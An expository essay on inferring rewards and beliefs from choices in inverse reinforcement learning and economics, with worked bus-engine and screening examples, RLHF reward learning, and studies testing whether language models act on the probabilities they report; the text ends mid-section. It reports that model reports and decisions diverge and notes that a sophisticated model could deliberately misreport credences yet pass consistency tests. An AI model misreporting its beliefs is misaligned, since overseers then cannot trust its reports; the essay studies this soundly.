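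In the model that the two fields share, an agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) and moves to a new state *s*′. It gives each possible new state a probability *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*), its transition belief. A discount factor *β* between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of rewards that come later. The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it is expected to lead to:

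$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

If the agent always took the best action, its choices would show only which action had the highest long-run value. Even a reward function that gave everything the same score would fit, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out, because every action would then be optimal. Both fields therefore assume that choices are noisy, and that the agent makes a mistake less often when it would cost more. In the standard version, the probabilities *π* of choosing two actions satisfy

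$$\log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

with values measured in units of the noise. Economists attribute the noise to private considerations that the observer can't see, while machine-learning researchers usually describe an agent that gains something from varying its actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two descriptions imply the same choice probabilities.

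Suppose the screening assistant, with its credence of 0.2 and its losses of 8 and 1, chooses in this way. Treating has an expected loss 0.8 lower than not treating, so the assistant treats about 69 percent of the time. We can infer this difference from the frequency, but not whether the two expected losses are 0.8 and 1.6 or 10 and 10.8.

### Nine unknowns and two observations

A simplified version of John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines has two states and two actions. Each month a manager finds that an engine is either good or worn, and either keeps it or replaces it. An observer who watches for long enough learns two numbers, the share of good engines that the manager replaces and the share of worn ones. The unknowns are more numerous:

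| Unknown | How many |
|---|---|
| Rewards, one for each action in each state | 4 |
| Transition beliefs: the probability of a worn engine next month, for each action in each state | 4 |
| Discount factor | 1 |
| Total | 9 |

More observations of the same manager would make the two shares more precise but would not add a third. Rawat and Rust likewise conclude that, without further restrictions, behaviour does not determine the rewards, the beliefs and the discount factor, whatever the number of states and actions.

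A common remedy is to assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, which economists call rational expectations. The observer can then estimate the transition probabilities by recording what happens to the engines. If the observer also assumes a discount factor, only the four rewards remain unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that the two observations still leave exactly two numbers free. For any long-run values assigned to a good engine and a worn one, exactly one reward function produces those values and the observed choices.

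The assumption of correct beliefs is strong. Rawat and Rust describe research by Axel Anderson and coauthors on professional tennis players, who choose where to direct each serve. Because a player wants to win the game, the researchers could treat the reward as known and use the choices to infer beliefs instead. They concluded that the players served suboptimally because they had distorted beliefs about how their choices affected their chances of winning.

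### Fixing one reward in each state

Economists usually remove the last two unknowns by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives this assumption as an example of the additional restriction that exact identification requires. In the bus example, the observer might know the price of a new engine.

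Kang proves in three steps that this is enough. Suppose replacing an engine has a reward of −2, the discount factor is 0.9, and the manager replaces 10 percent of good engines and 50 percent of worn ones. A replaced engine is good the next month. If the manager keeps the engine, a good one wears out with probability 0.5 and a worn one stays worn.

1. The choice frequencies give the difference in long-run value between keeping and replacing. It is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, for a good engine and 0 for a worn one.
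2. The known reward gives the value of each state. In this model, a state's value equals the long-run value of any action there minus the logarithm of that action's probability. For a good engine, *V* = −2 + 0.9*V* + 2.30, so *V* is about 3.03. For a worn engine, *V* = −2 + 0.9 × 3.03 + 0.69, or about 1.42.
3. Subtracting the discounted future value from the long-run value of keeping an engine leaves its immediate reward. This is about 0.92 for a good engine and −0.55 for a worn one.

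The last step uses the manager's transition beliefs, so if the manager thinks a good engine wears out with probability 0.25, the same choices imply that running one is worth 0.56 instead of 0.92. Each reward reproduces both replacement rates exactly when paired with the belief used to infer it.

The known reward has to be right too. If replacement has a reward of −3 in both states, every reward falls by 1 and no prediction changes. But if it is −3 only for worn engines, running a good engine is worth 1.37. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, because the model can still fit any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a reward that fits perfectly can still give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Their warning matters more for separate elicitation, because combining the reward with newly reported beliefs is such a change.

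### Watching the agent in two environments

Another way to identify the reward is to observe the same agent in an environment with different transition probabilities. If the manager also runs buses on a hilly route, where a good engine wears out with probability 0.8, the replacement rates on the two routes together determine all four rewards up to a common constant. A second route where engines wear out at the same rate would add no information. Cao and colleagues give the general condition, which is that the two environments together must reveal any non-constant shift in the values. A difference in discount factors can also be enough.

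This method requires the rewards to be the same on both routes. The manager must also know both wear rates, or the observer must know what the manager takes them to be. If the manager has not noticed that the hills damage engines, they will replace engines equally often on both routes. An observer who assumes that the manager knows the wear rates would wrongly infer that the manager cares less about having a good engine.

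Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose environments when expert demonstrations are expensive. Their method first cycles through all the environments. Once it has a reliable estimate of the reward, it repeatedly selects the environment whose demonstrations would add the most information about the reward. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. They assume that the expert acts optimally, apart from a known amount of noise, in every environment the method selects. If the expert does worse than this, their guarantees include an additional error proportional to the shortfall.

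### Reward shaping depends on beliefs

Reward shaping is a way of moving reward between the present and the future without changing what the agent does. Andrew Ng and colleagues described it in 1999. Choose any number *h*(*s*) for each state, and replace the reward *r* with

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The agent receives extra reward for heading towards states with a high *h*, and loses an offsetting amount on arrival. The long-run value of every action in state *s* changes by the same amount, −*h*(*s*), so the differences between actions stay the same. Cao and colleagues show that, for a fixed discount factor and fixed transition beliefs, only reward functions related in this way produce the same choice probabilities.

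The advance depends on the agent's transition belief *p*, so two rewards that are equivalent under one belief can make different actions optimal under another. Suppose action *a* has reward 1, action *b* has reward 0, and there are no other rewards. The agent believes that each action leads to a state G with probability 0.5. Let *h* be 10 at G and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting. The advance is then 10 × 0.5 = 5 for either action, so the shaped rewards are 6 and 5, and the reward in G falls by 10.

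Now suppose the agent reports that *a* leads to G with probability 0.8 and *b* with probability 0.2:

| | Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward, chances of 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | *a* |
| Shaped reward, chances of 0.5 and 0.5 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 5 − 5 = 0 | *a* |
| Original reward, chances of 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0 | *a* |
| Shaped reward, chances of 0.8 and 0.2 | 6 − 8 = −2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | *b* |

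An observer cannot tell from the choices used to fit the reward whether they found the original or the shaped version. If they found the shaped one, combining it with the reported chances reverses the recommendation, even though the agent doesn't care about G. More accurate reports would not help, because the shaped reward already contains advances calculated with the old chances. Watching the agent choose when it believed the chances were 0.8 and 0.2 would rule out the shaped reward, because the agent would still prefer *a*.

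Some predictions don't depend on which version the observer found. If someone offers the agent a bonus of 2 for taking *b* and its beliefs stay the same, both rewards imply that it will switch to *b*. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and coauthors that identifies important classes of such predictions. Predictions about what the agent would do with different transition beliefs generally do depend on the version.

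Some methods try to learn the shaping term and remove it. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's actions from a learner's, and its score has one part for the reward and another for shaping. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot in which Justin Fu and colleagues disabled two legs after training. A robot that had learned by imitation failed completely, but one with a reward from the adversarial method developed a new crawling gait. Kang shows that separating the two parts requires restrictive conditions: the reward must depend only on the state, each action must have only one possible result, the states must be suitably connected, and training must reach an exact optimum. If the conditions on actions and training hold but either of the other two fails, the classifier recovers only the logarithm of the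 expert's choice probabilities, which an observer could have estimated by counting the expert's choices. If training falls short of the optimum, even that isn't guaranteed, because the classifier's score may reflect the learner's current behaviour instead of the expert's.

### The screening assistant's reward under different odds

The same reversal can occur in a single decision with no later states. The loss ratio is the loss from a missed illness divided by the loss from a needless treatment. The assistant treats a patient when the odds of illness multiplied by this ratio exceed 1. With odds of 1/4 and a loss ratio of 8, the product is 2, so treating is better.

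A learner can find this product from the assistant's choice frequencies. The assistant treats about 69 percent of the time when the alternative is to wait, and 50 percent of the time when the alternative is to wait with a backup test that catches half of all illnesses. Let *m* and *n* be the weights (credence times loss) of a missed illness and a needless treatment. The two frequencies give

$$m - n = 0.8, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}m - n = 0$$

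so *m* is 1.6, *n* is 0.8 and their ratio is 2. If the learner assumes that illness and health are equally likely, it infers losses of 3.2 and 1.6, which is a cost ratio of 2. With even odds, this reward reproduces all the assistant's choice frequencies.

Suppose a developer asks the assistant for its credence, gets an honest answer of 0.2 and combines it with the learned losses. The expected loss is 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.64 for waiting and 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 for treating. Waiting therefore has the lower expected loss, although the assistant treats more often than not. The assistant reported its credence correctly, but the learned reward fits its choices only when combined with a credence it does not have.

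*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) addresses a similar problem in sequential decisions. It treats the agent's reward, the agent's belief about how the world changes, and how the world actually changes as three separate unknowns. It argues that a wrong transition model can make the estimated reward wrong, and proposes learning the reward and the dynamics together.

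### How a fitted reward hides errors in reports

The developer could avoid the mismatch by using the reported credences to fit the reward from the start. The pair would then predict the assistant's choices, but it could do so even if the reports were wrong.

Suppose the assistant always reports twice the odds on which it acts. Its operative credence, the one that accounts for its choices together with its utility, is 0.2 for one patient, but it reports 1/3, which means odds of 1/2. A learner who uses the reports infers a cost ratio of 4 instead of 8. Here are three patients:

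| Operative odds | × cost ratio of 8 | Reported odds | × fitted cost ratio of 4 | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | treat |
| 1/6 | 1.33 | 1/3 | 1.33 | treat |
| 1/10 | 0.8 | 1/5 | 0.8 | wait |

In general, if the agent's operative odds are *o*, its cost ratio is *L* and it reports *k* times the odds, the fitted ratio is *L*/*k*, and

$$(k\,o) \times \frac{L}{k} = o \times L$$

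The learned reward compensates exactly for the error in the reported credences, so the two pairs agree about which act is better for every patient. As with the rescaled pairs, new evidence wouldn't reveal the error, because a test result multiplies the reported odds and the operative odds by the same factor.

Other kinds of error can be detected. Suppose the assistant reports the square root of its operative odds, so that 1/100 becomes 1/10. Without a backup test, it is indifferent between treating and waiting at operative odds of 1/8, which it reports as about 0.35. With a test that catches half of all illnesses, it is indifferent at operative odds of 1/4, which it reports as 0.5. The test halves the expected loss from waiting, so the odds at indifference should double. The reported odds rise by only about 41 percent, so no single ratio of losses fits both points.

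To detect a constant factor, the developer needs to measure the losses without using the reports, for example by finding the stated chance of illness at which the assistant is indifferent. That chance is 1/9, which implies a loss ratio of 8, not 4.

The hidden error affects decisions once someone corrects the credences. Suppose a hospital discovers that the assistant reports twice the correct odds, so it halves the reported odds but doesn't refit the reward. For the second patient in the table, the corrected odds of 1/6 times the fitted ratio of 4 is 0.67. This is below 1, so the hospital would wait, although the assistant's own values favour treatment. The correction makes the decision worse by those values because the fitted reward was compensating for the doubled odds.

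### Whose values does the reward describe?

Whether a reward belongs with an agent's reported credences depends on where the reward came from:

| Source of the reward | What the data determine | Whom the reward and the reports represent together |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices, fitted with its reports | the losses that reconcile its reports with its choices | the agent's choices, and also its beliefs and values if it acts on the credences it reports |
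| The agent's choices, fitted with assumed beliefs | the losses it would need to have if it held those beliefs | no one, unless the reports match the assumed beliefs |
| Other people's comparisons | those people's values, if the learner models their comparisons correctly | neither the agent nor the people who made the comparisons |

To fit a reward using an agent's reported beliefs, as some experiments with language models do, an observer needs a report of every belief that affects the agent's choices. In the bus example, the manager would have to report four probabilities, one for each action in each state. *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters* (2023) uses people's surveyed beliefs in this way to predict how they would respond to new policies. It recommends asking about several time horizons and about what people would expect in particular circumstances, and surveying the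 same people repeatedly. Even with complete reports, the observer needs a known reward in each state or a second environment. Otherwise the data don't determine the shaping term, and the fitted reward may no longer predict choices if the agent's reports later change.

Fitting a reward with assumed beliefs is often the only option when nobody has asked the agent anything. The reward then depends on those beliefs, so anyone who uses it to explain the agent's choices has to assume the same ones. Rawat and Rust note that many recent methods avoid estimating transition probabilities by learning directly from recorded transitions. These methods still implicitly assume that the agent's beliefs are correct.

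*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises impossibility results by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann for attempts to avoid the assumption by learning the agent's rewards, beliefs and habits of choice all at once. A learner that prefers the simplest overall explanation will always have degenerate explanations available that don't solve the problem satisfactorily. Skalse and Abate add that the usual models of choice are inaccurate for people, who often avoid risk and don't discount the future at a constant rate. An observer who ignores these habits will attribute their effects to the reward, as the learner did with the effects of the assistant's credence.

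### Rewards from human comparisons

Developers of language models often learn a reward from human feedback. Evaluators see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and the developers fit a reward function to their answers. They then train the model to produce responses that score highly. The usual statistical model for the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

$$P(\text{response 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

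If 73 percent of evaluators prefer the first of two responses, its reward is higher by about 1. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another, because adding a constant to every reward for one prompt doesn't change those comparisons.

The evaluators' beliefs can also enter the reward. Suppose evaluators compare a record in which the assistant treats a patient with one in which it waits, and neither record shows whether the patient was ill. Like the assistant, they assign a loss of 8 to leaving an ill patient untreated and 1 to treating a healthy one, but they think the probability of illness is 0.5. They expect a loss of 0.5 from treating and 4 from waiting, so the fitted reward for treating is higher by 3.5. If the assistant has good evidence that the probability is only 0.05, waiting is better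 by the evaluators' own losses, with an expected loss of 0.4 against 0.95 for treating. But the reward applies to the acts and already includes the evaluators' credence, so the assistant's credence can't be substituted. If the records showed the outcomes, the comparisons would give the losses, which the developer could combine with any credence.

Evaluators often have to judge behaviour before its consequences are known. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies this problem with a robot that should quickly reach a treasure on a grid. An evaluator compares a short path to the left edge with a path that takes twice as many steps and ends elsewhere. The evaluator may prefer the short path because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure.

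What a learner infers from this preference depends on its model of how people compare paths:

- **Partial return.** The evaluator adds up the rewards along the path and ignores what might happen next. This model implies that they would prefer the short path whatever they believed about the grid, since it costs less.
- **Cumulative advantage.** The evaluator judges how good each move was compared with the best available one. A learner that knows the left edge is a dead end, and assumes that the evaluator knows it too, concludes that the evaluator must place a high value on the left edge itself.
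- **Bootstrapped return.** The evaluator adds up the rewards along the path and then adds an estimate *V* of what will follow from its last position. The learner fits *V* together with the reward, so the mistaken belief raises *V* at the left edge and leaves the reward alone.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the bootstrapped model can separate goals from beliefs under two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the evaluator's preferences among lotteries over complete, infinitely long paths. The second is that the evaluator prefers one partial path to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. In that future, the starting position must not affect how often the robot visits each state in the long run. Under these axioms, any reward function that fits the evaluator's comparisons when combined with some *V* also represents their preferences over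 complete paths, even if their beliefs about the grid are false.

The theorem requires comparisons among all partial paths, including ones that start in different places. If the two paths in each pair started in the same place and each move had only one possible result, the learner could add a shaping term to the reward and subtract *h* from *V* without changing any comparison. The feedback on language models described above has this limitation, because the two responses being compared follow the same prompt.

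Errors in the learner's beliefs can also distort the learned reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that cannot observe the true state and has to estimate it. The learner uses these estimates to describe the paths that people compare, so errors in them add a term to the reward error beyond the usual sampling error. Collecting more comparisons reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct the estimates.

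Even if the learner recovers the evaluators' values perfectly, combining them with a language model's reported credences is like combining a doctor's probabilities with a patient's values. We can use the result to work out what the model should do for people with those values, if its credences deserve their trust. But it doesn't explain what the model does, because training favours responses that score highly, and a model could learn to produce them without weighing outcomes by the probabilities it reports.

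## Do the reported probabilities of language models guide their choices?

Suppose the screening assistant is a language model, a program that generates text. A developer asks it for the probability that a patient is ill and, in a separate conversation, whether to treat the patient. The model may have learned to write plausible probabilities and plausible decisions without using one to reach the other. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tested whether the two are consistent.

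### Reading a credence from a language model

The easiest method is to ask for a number. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a patient to the model and ask for the probabilities of "No" and "Yes", each between 0 and 1. When they repeated the question about the same patient, the reports had an average standard deviation of about 0.1, so a report of 0.2 could easily have been 0.1 or 0.3. Telling the models that their reports would be scored with a squared-error rule changed the reports of two of the model families no more than asking again did, but moved those of a third by about 0.22.

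A developer who can see the model's calculations may instead ask whether the patient is ill and look at the probability of each possible next token. If "yes" has probability 0.12 and "no" has 0.48, dividing each by their total gives 0.2 for "yes". But this is the probability that the model will write "yes" rather than "no", which need not be its credence that the patient is ill. A model that had learned always to give the more likely answer would write "no" almost every time, even if it acted on a credence of 0.2.

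The third method uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict, for example, whether a statement is true from the model's internal activity. Yamin and colleagues point out that training a probe usually requires labelled examples. These labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to interpret the probe's output as the model's own belief. Yamin and colleagues instead use the numbers that the model states, which are also available for models whose internal workings are secret.

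### Calibration and agreement with choices

Reports are well calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the events assigned a probability of 20 percent happen. This is separate from the linking condition, which concerns how the reports relate to the agent's choices. If the assistant reports a 20 percent probability of illness when the true rate is 40 percent, the report is wrong, but the assistant may still act on it. Its reports could also be perfectly calibrated even though it ignores them and treats every patient.

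*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* concerns calibration. All the models tested were overconfident about succeeding at tasks, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they were more likely to complete.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examines whether models act on their stated confidence when they may abstain and wrong answers are penalised. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. A model that maximises its expected score should answer only if its confidence is above 0.8. The models' stated confidence was often informative, but they kept answering even when penalties were high. They scored far lower than they would have by using their stated confidence to decide when to answer.

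Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four non-reasoning models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. Reported confidence was more closely related to this decision than to whether the answer was right. This is consistent with the penalty experiments, because a model can commit more often when its confidence is higher and still commit far too often for the penalty it faces.

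### Two tests that leave the utility open

Experiments with people usually assume that the subjects want more money. Yamin and colleagues consider a comparable assumption hard to justify for a language model, so their tests allow any utility that depends only on the action and the true state, and not on the patient's description. Otherwise any behaviour would fit, since the utility could assign a high value to treating patients with a particular description. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, argues more generally that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise anything, so attributing beliefs requires some standard of rationality.

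The standard here is fairly loose. After reading a description *x*, a near-rational agent chooses the probabilities *q*ₐ of its actions to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a \sum_\theta P(\theta|x)\,u(a,\theta) - C(q)$$

where *θ* is the true state and *C* is a strictly convex penalty on the choice probabilities. One penalty produces the noisy choices that inverse reinforcement learning assumes. Another describes an agent that is reluctant to depart from a default policy. If such an agent reports the credences on which it acts, two conditions must hold:

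- **Sufficiency.** Among cases with the same report, the action carries no further information about the outcome.
- **Monotonicity.** As the reported probability of illness rises, choices shift towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill.

Sufficiency follows because the description affects the agent's choice only through its credence. It can fail if the assistant acts on a credence of 0.1 for some patients and 0.3 for others, but reports 0.2 for all of them. With its losses of 8 and 1, it treats the patients at 0.3 and waits with those at 0.1. If these credences are accurate, 30 percent of the patients it treats are ill, compared with 10 percent of the others, so its decisions contain information about illness that its reports leave out.

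For monotonicity, suppose the agent chooses *q* at credence *p* and *q*′ at a higher credence *p*′. Write *v*(*p*) for the list of expected utilities of the actions at *p*. Each choice is optimal at its own credence, so

$$q \cdot v(p) - C(q) \ge q' \cdot v(p) - C(q')$$

$$q' \cdot v(p') - C(q') \ge q \cdot v(p') - C(q)$$

Adding the two lines cancels the penalties and leaves (*q*′ − *q*) · (*v*(*p*′) − *v*(*p*)) ≥ 0. With two states, the expected utility of action *a* changes by (*p*′ − *p*)*d*ₐ, where *d*ₐ is the action's utility when the patient is ill minus its utility when the patient is healthy. Hence

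$$\sum_a q'_a d_a \ge \sum_a q_a d_a$$

For the assistant, *d* is 1 for treating and −8 for waiting, so the share of patients it treats can't fall as its credence rises.

Neither condition implies the other. An assistant that treats patients when it reports 0.1 or 0.5 but not when it reports 0.3, and ignores everything else about them, satisfies sufficiency but not monotonicity. The assistant that reports 0.2 for two different credences violates sufficiency, but it may still satisfy monotonicity by treating more patients at every higher report.

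Yamin and colleagues prove that if the two conditions hold, there is a near-rational agent that holds the reported credences and behaves exactly as the model does. A theorem of R. Tyrrell Rockafellar implies that, given monotonicity, some convex penalty makes the observed choice probabilities optimal at every report. We can then construct an agent that believes each report and draws its action with those probabilities, ignoring everything else about the patient. Because of sufficiency, this agent still reproduces how often each combination of report, action and outcome occurs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the penalty is strictly convex, so the conditions exactly describe a slightly wider class of agents than the original definition does.

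### Results from four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, counting GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and with high reasoning as two models. The tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease from heart recordings, diabetes from a health survey, and fever and colic in children from probability networks built by a paediatric expert. For each task, the researchers sampled 200 patients and repeated the questions five times. The models reported a probability in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred, without being told how bad each outcome would be.

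All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition from the model's reported probability alone, and then from that probability and the model's action. Nine combinations showed strict monotonicity, with a 95 percent confidence interval entirely above zero. Another six were compatible with weak monotonicity, and the remaining one, Llama on the fever task, violated even weak monotonicity.

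| Model | Reduction in prediction error from adding the action (95% interval) | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 2 of 4 |

The failures of sufficiency are therefore small for most of the models, though the average reduction in error for the heart disease task was about 16 percent. Some of the failure may come from noise. If a model acts on a stable credence but its report varies by 0.1 from one conversation to the next, its action will contain information that any single report lacks. A failed sufficiency test shows that the report is an incomplete summary, but it does not show whether the model used a different belief or reported the same one imprecisely.

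Recalibrating the reports did not remove the failures. This is to be expected, because recalibration adjusts the numbers without changing their order. It can merge different reports into one, but it can't distinguish patients who already had the same report.

A model's reported probabilities can agree with its choices and still break the laws of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke identities that any probability function must satisfy, in ways that resemble human errors. Yamin and colleagues tested one such identity. The probability a model gives for illness should equal the average of the probabilities it gives after learning a further fact about the patient, weighted by how likely it considers each possible fact. The models were usually much less consistent than a statistical predictor trained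 on the true probabilities, and those that did well on the tests with choices did not always do well on this one.

### Distorted reports that pass both tests

With two states, the tests can't confirm the numerical values of the reports. Let the model's operative credence be *p*, and suppose it reports *r* = *g*(*p*), where *g* is any strictly increasing function. Two patients have the same *r* exactly when they have the same *p*, so grouping patients by *r* produces the same groups, and sufficiency holds for both sets of numbers or for neither. Monotonicity depends only on which of two reports is higher, and *g* preserves the order. So the distorted reports pass or fail both tests exactly as the undistorted ones would. (With limited data, the estimated size of a sufficiency failure may change slightly, because one of the estimators uses distances between reports.)

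For example, suppose the screening assistant makes noisy choices as before, but reports the square of its operative credence:

| Operative credence | Share of patients treated | Squared report | Reversed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Suppose an observer takes the squared reports literally and treats a 50 percent share as a sign of indifference. The observer would find the assistant indifferent at a report of 1/81 and conclude that a missed illness is 80 times as bad for the assistant as a needless treatment, when it is only 8 times as bad.

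Even the reversed reports in the last column pass the tests, although the share of treated patients falls as these reports rise. They pass because the tests allow any utility, including one on which treatment is better for healthy patients than for ill ones. An observer could reject that utility as absurd, but only by assuming something about the model's values, which the tests were meant to avoid.

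The monotonicity test is stricter when there are more states, but some distortions still pass. If a model moves its credences in three states halfway towards 1/3 before reporting them, the reported credences still give the same expected utility for every action when paired with a different set of utilities, and so explain the same choices.

Yamin and colleagues say that passing the test is closer to failing to falsify the report than to proving that the model holds the belief. They add that a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport and still pass. A developer needs some independent information about the utilities to check the reported probabilities themselves.

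### Costs fitted to the models' decisions

The model's own description of its values is one source of such information. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked each of the same four models, on the same tasks, what relative costs it would assign to a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. They also fitted costs to the model's decisions, using its reported probabilities as its beliefs.

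To compare the two, they counted how often the model took the action with the lowest expected loss. For instance, a model with the screening assistant's credence and losses should defer if deferring has a loss of 0.5, because either diagnosis has a higher expected loss.

| Model | Self-described costs | Self-described costs for the particular patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs when the prompt includes the model's own report |
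|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The columns for self-described costs fully test separate elicitation, because the credences, costs and decisions all come from different questions. For every model, the separately elicited credences and costs often fail to predict the decision. The fitted costs have an advantage because the fitting procedure selected them to explain the decisions, but for Llama they predict its decisions barely better than its self-described costs for individual patients.

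All four models described false negatives as worse, relative to false positives, than their fitted rewards imply. But errors in the reported beliefs can distort the fitted rewards, so if a model overstates the probability of illness, even an accurate description of its preferences will look exaggerated. Yamin and colleagues found that random noise in the reports changed the median fitted ratios by at most 2.5 percent, and that averaging five reports changed them by less than 2 percent. These checks address random errors but not a consistent bias in the reports.

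As the last column of the table shows, the models became more decisive and their fitted cost of deferring rose when the prompt included the probability they had reported. Including it should have made no difference if they had already been acting on that probability. Supplying the correct probability had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much the correct probabilities would have reduced each model's losses if its costs had stayed the same, and compared this with the actual reduction. The correlation was weakly negative, at −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they also used the costs fitted to the new decisions.

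They conclude that supplying a probability changes the model's effective preferences as well as its information. This resembles the earlier case of an assistant whose losses changed with the chance of illness it imagined. Another possible explanation is that the model didn't use its reported probability until someone put it in the prompt. The fitting procedure can't distinguish between these explanations, because it attributes whatever the reported credence doesn't explain to the losses.

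Specifying the costs in the prompt had more predictable effects. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the specified ones, but they often fell short or overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way. The actual reduction in loss correlated at 0.56 with the reduction predicted by assuming that the model fully adopted the specified costs, and at 0.91 with the reduction predicted from the costs it seemed to adopt. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a tendency for models to revert to their own preferences. A developer who writes a cost function into the prompt therefore can't assume that the model will combine it with the reported probabilities when making decisions.

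### Utilities from choices between outcomes

A developer could instead try to measure the model's utilities using gambles with stated chances. This requires the model to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms at least approximately. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested these axioms on several families of models and found that models satisfied them more often when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose between sure sums and gambles almost exactly by expected value. It weighted outcomes by close to their stated probabilities and valued money almost linearly.

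The same model strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 percent chance to one with an unknown mix of winning and losing. If it still prefers the known bet when the winning and losing sides of the unknown bet are swapped, its choices violate additivity in the way Ellsberg described, and a utility measured with stated chances won't predict its choices under uncertainty. Context also matters, since the model almost never gambled after a prompt told it to feel fear.

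Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, examined whether utilities that explain one kind of choice carry over to other behaviour. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94 percent of held-out choices.

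They then gave the models writing tasks in the form of a competition. The prompt promised that, if the model's essay or translation won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Other models judged the results without seeing the promise. Here is how often the judges preferred the version that one would expect to be better:

| Difference between the two prompts | Share preferred | Model–task combinations with a clear effect |
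|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome rather than low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Explicit request for great effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer rather than "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The effort instructions show that the models could produce better work and that the judges could recognise it, but the utilities made no detectable difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model elsewhere.

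Expected utility predicts more effort only if the model's credence in the preferred outcome rises with effort. Zhou and Ackerman did not measure whether it does. If a model gives almost no credence to the sponsor's promise, even a large difference in utility adds almost nothing to the expected utility of writing well. The models did respond somewhat to the promised consequences, since a clearly harmful cause lowered the share of wins to 40.5 percent compared with a competition that had no sponsor. But training may have taught them to perform worse on harmful requests without calculating consequences. The experiment is strong evidence against using these utilities to predict effort, but weaker evidence that the utilities are wrong, because the relevant credences were not measured.

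### One hidden belief behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, address the noise in individual reports by treating every response as an imperfect reading of a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions:

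- three about probability, answered with a number, a range or a verbal rating;
- one decision without further instructions;
- four decisions with a stated probability threshold;
- four decisions with stated costs for the two kinds of error;
- four bets with stated payoffs.

The last three kinds match. A threshold of 20 percent, a false negative that costs four times as much as a false positive, and a bet that gains 4 points or loses 1 should all lead to the same choice. For each decision *j*, the statistical model is

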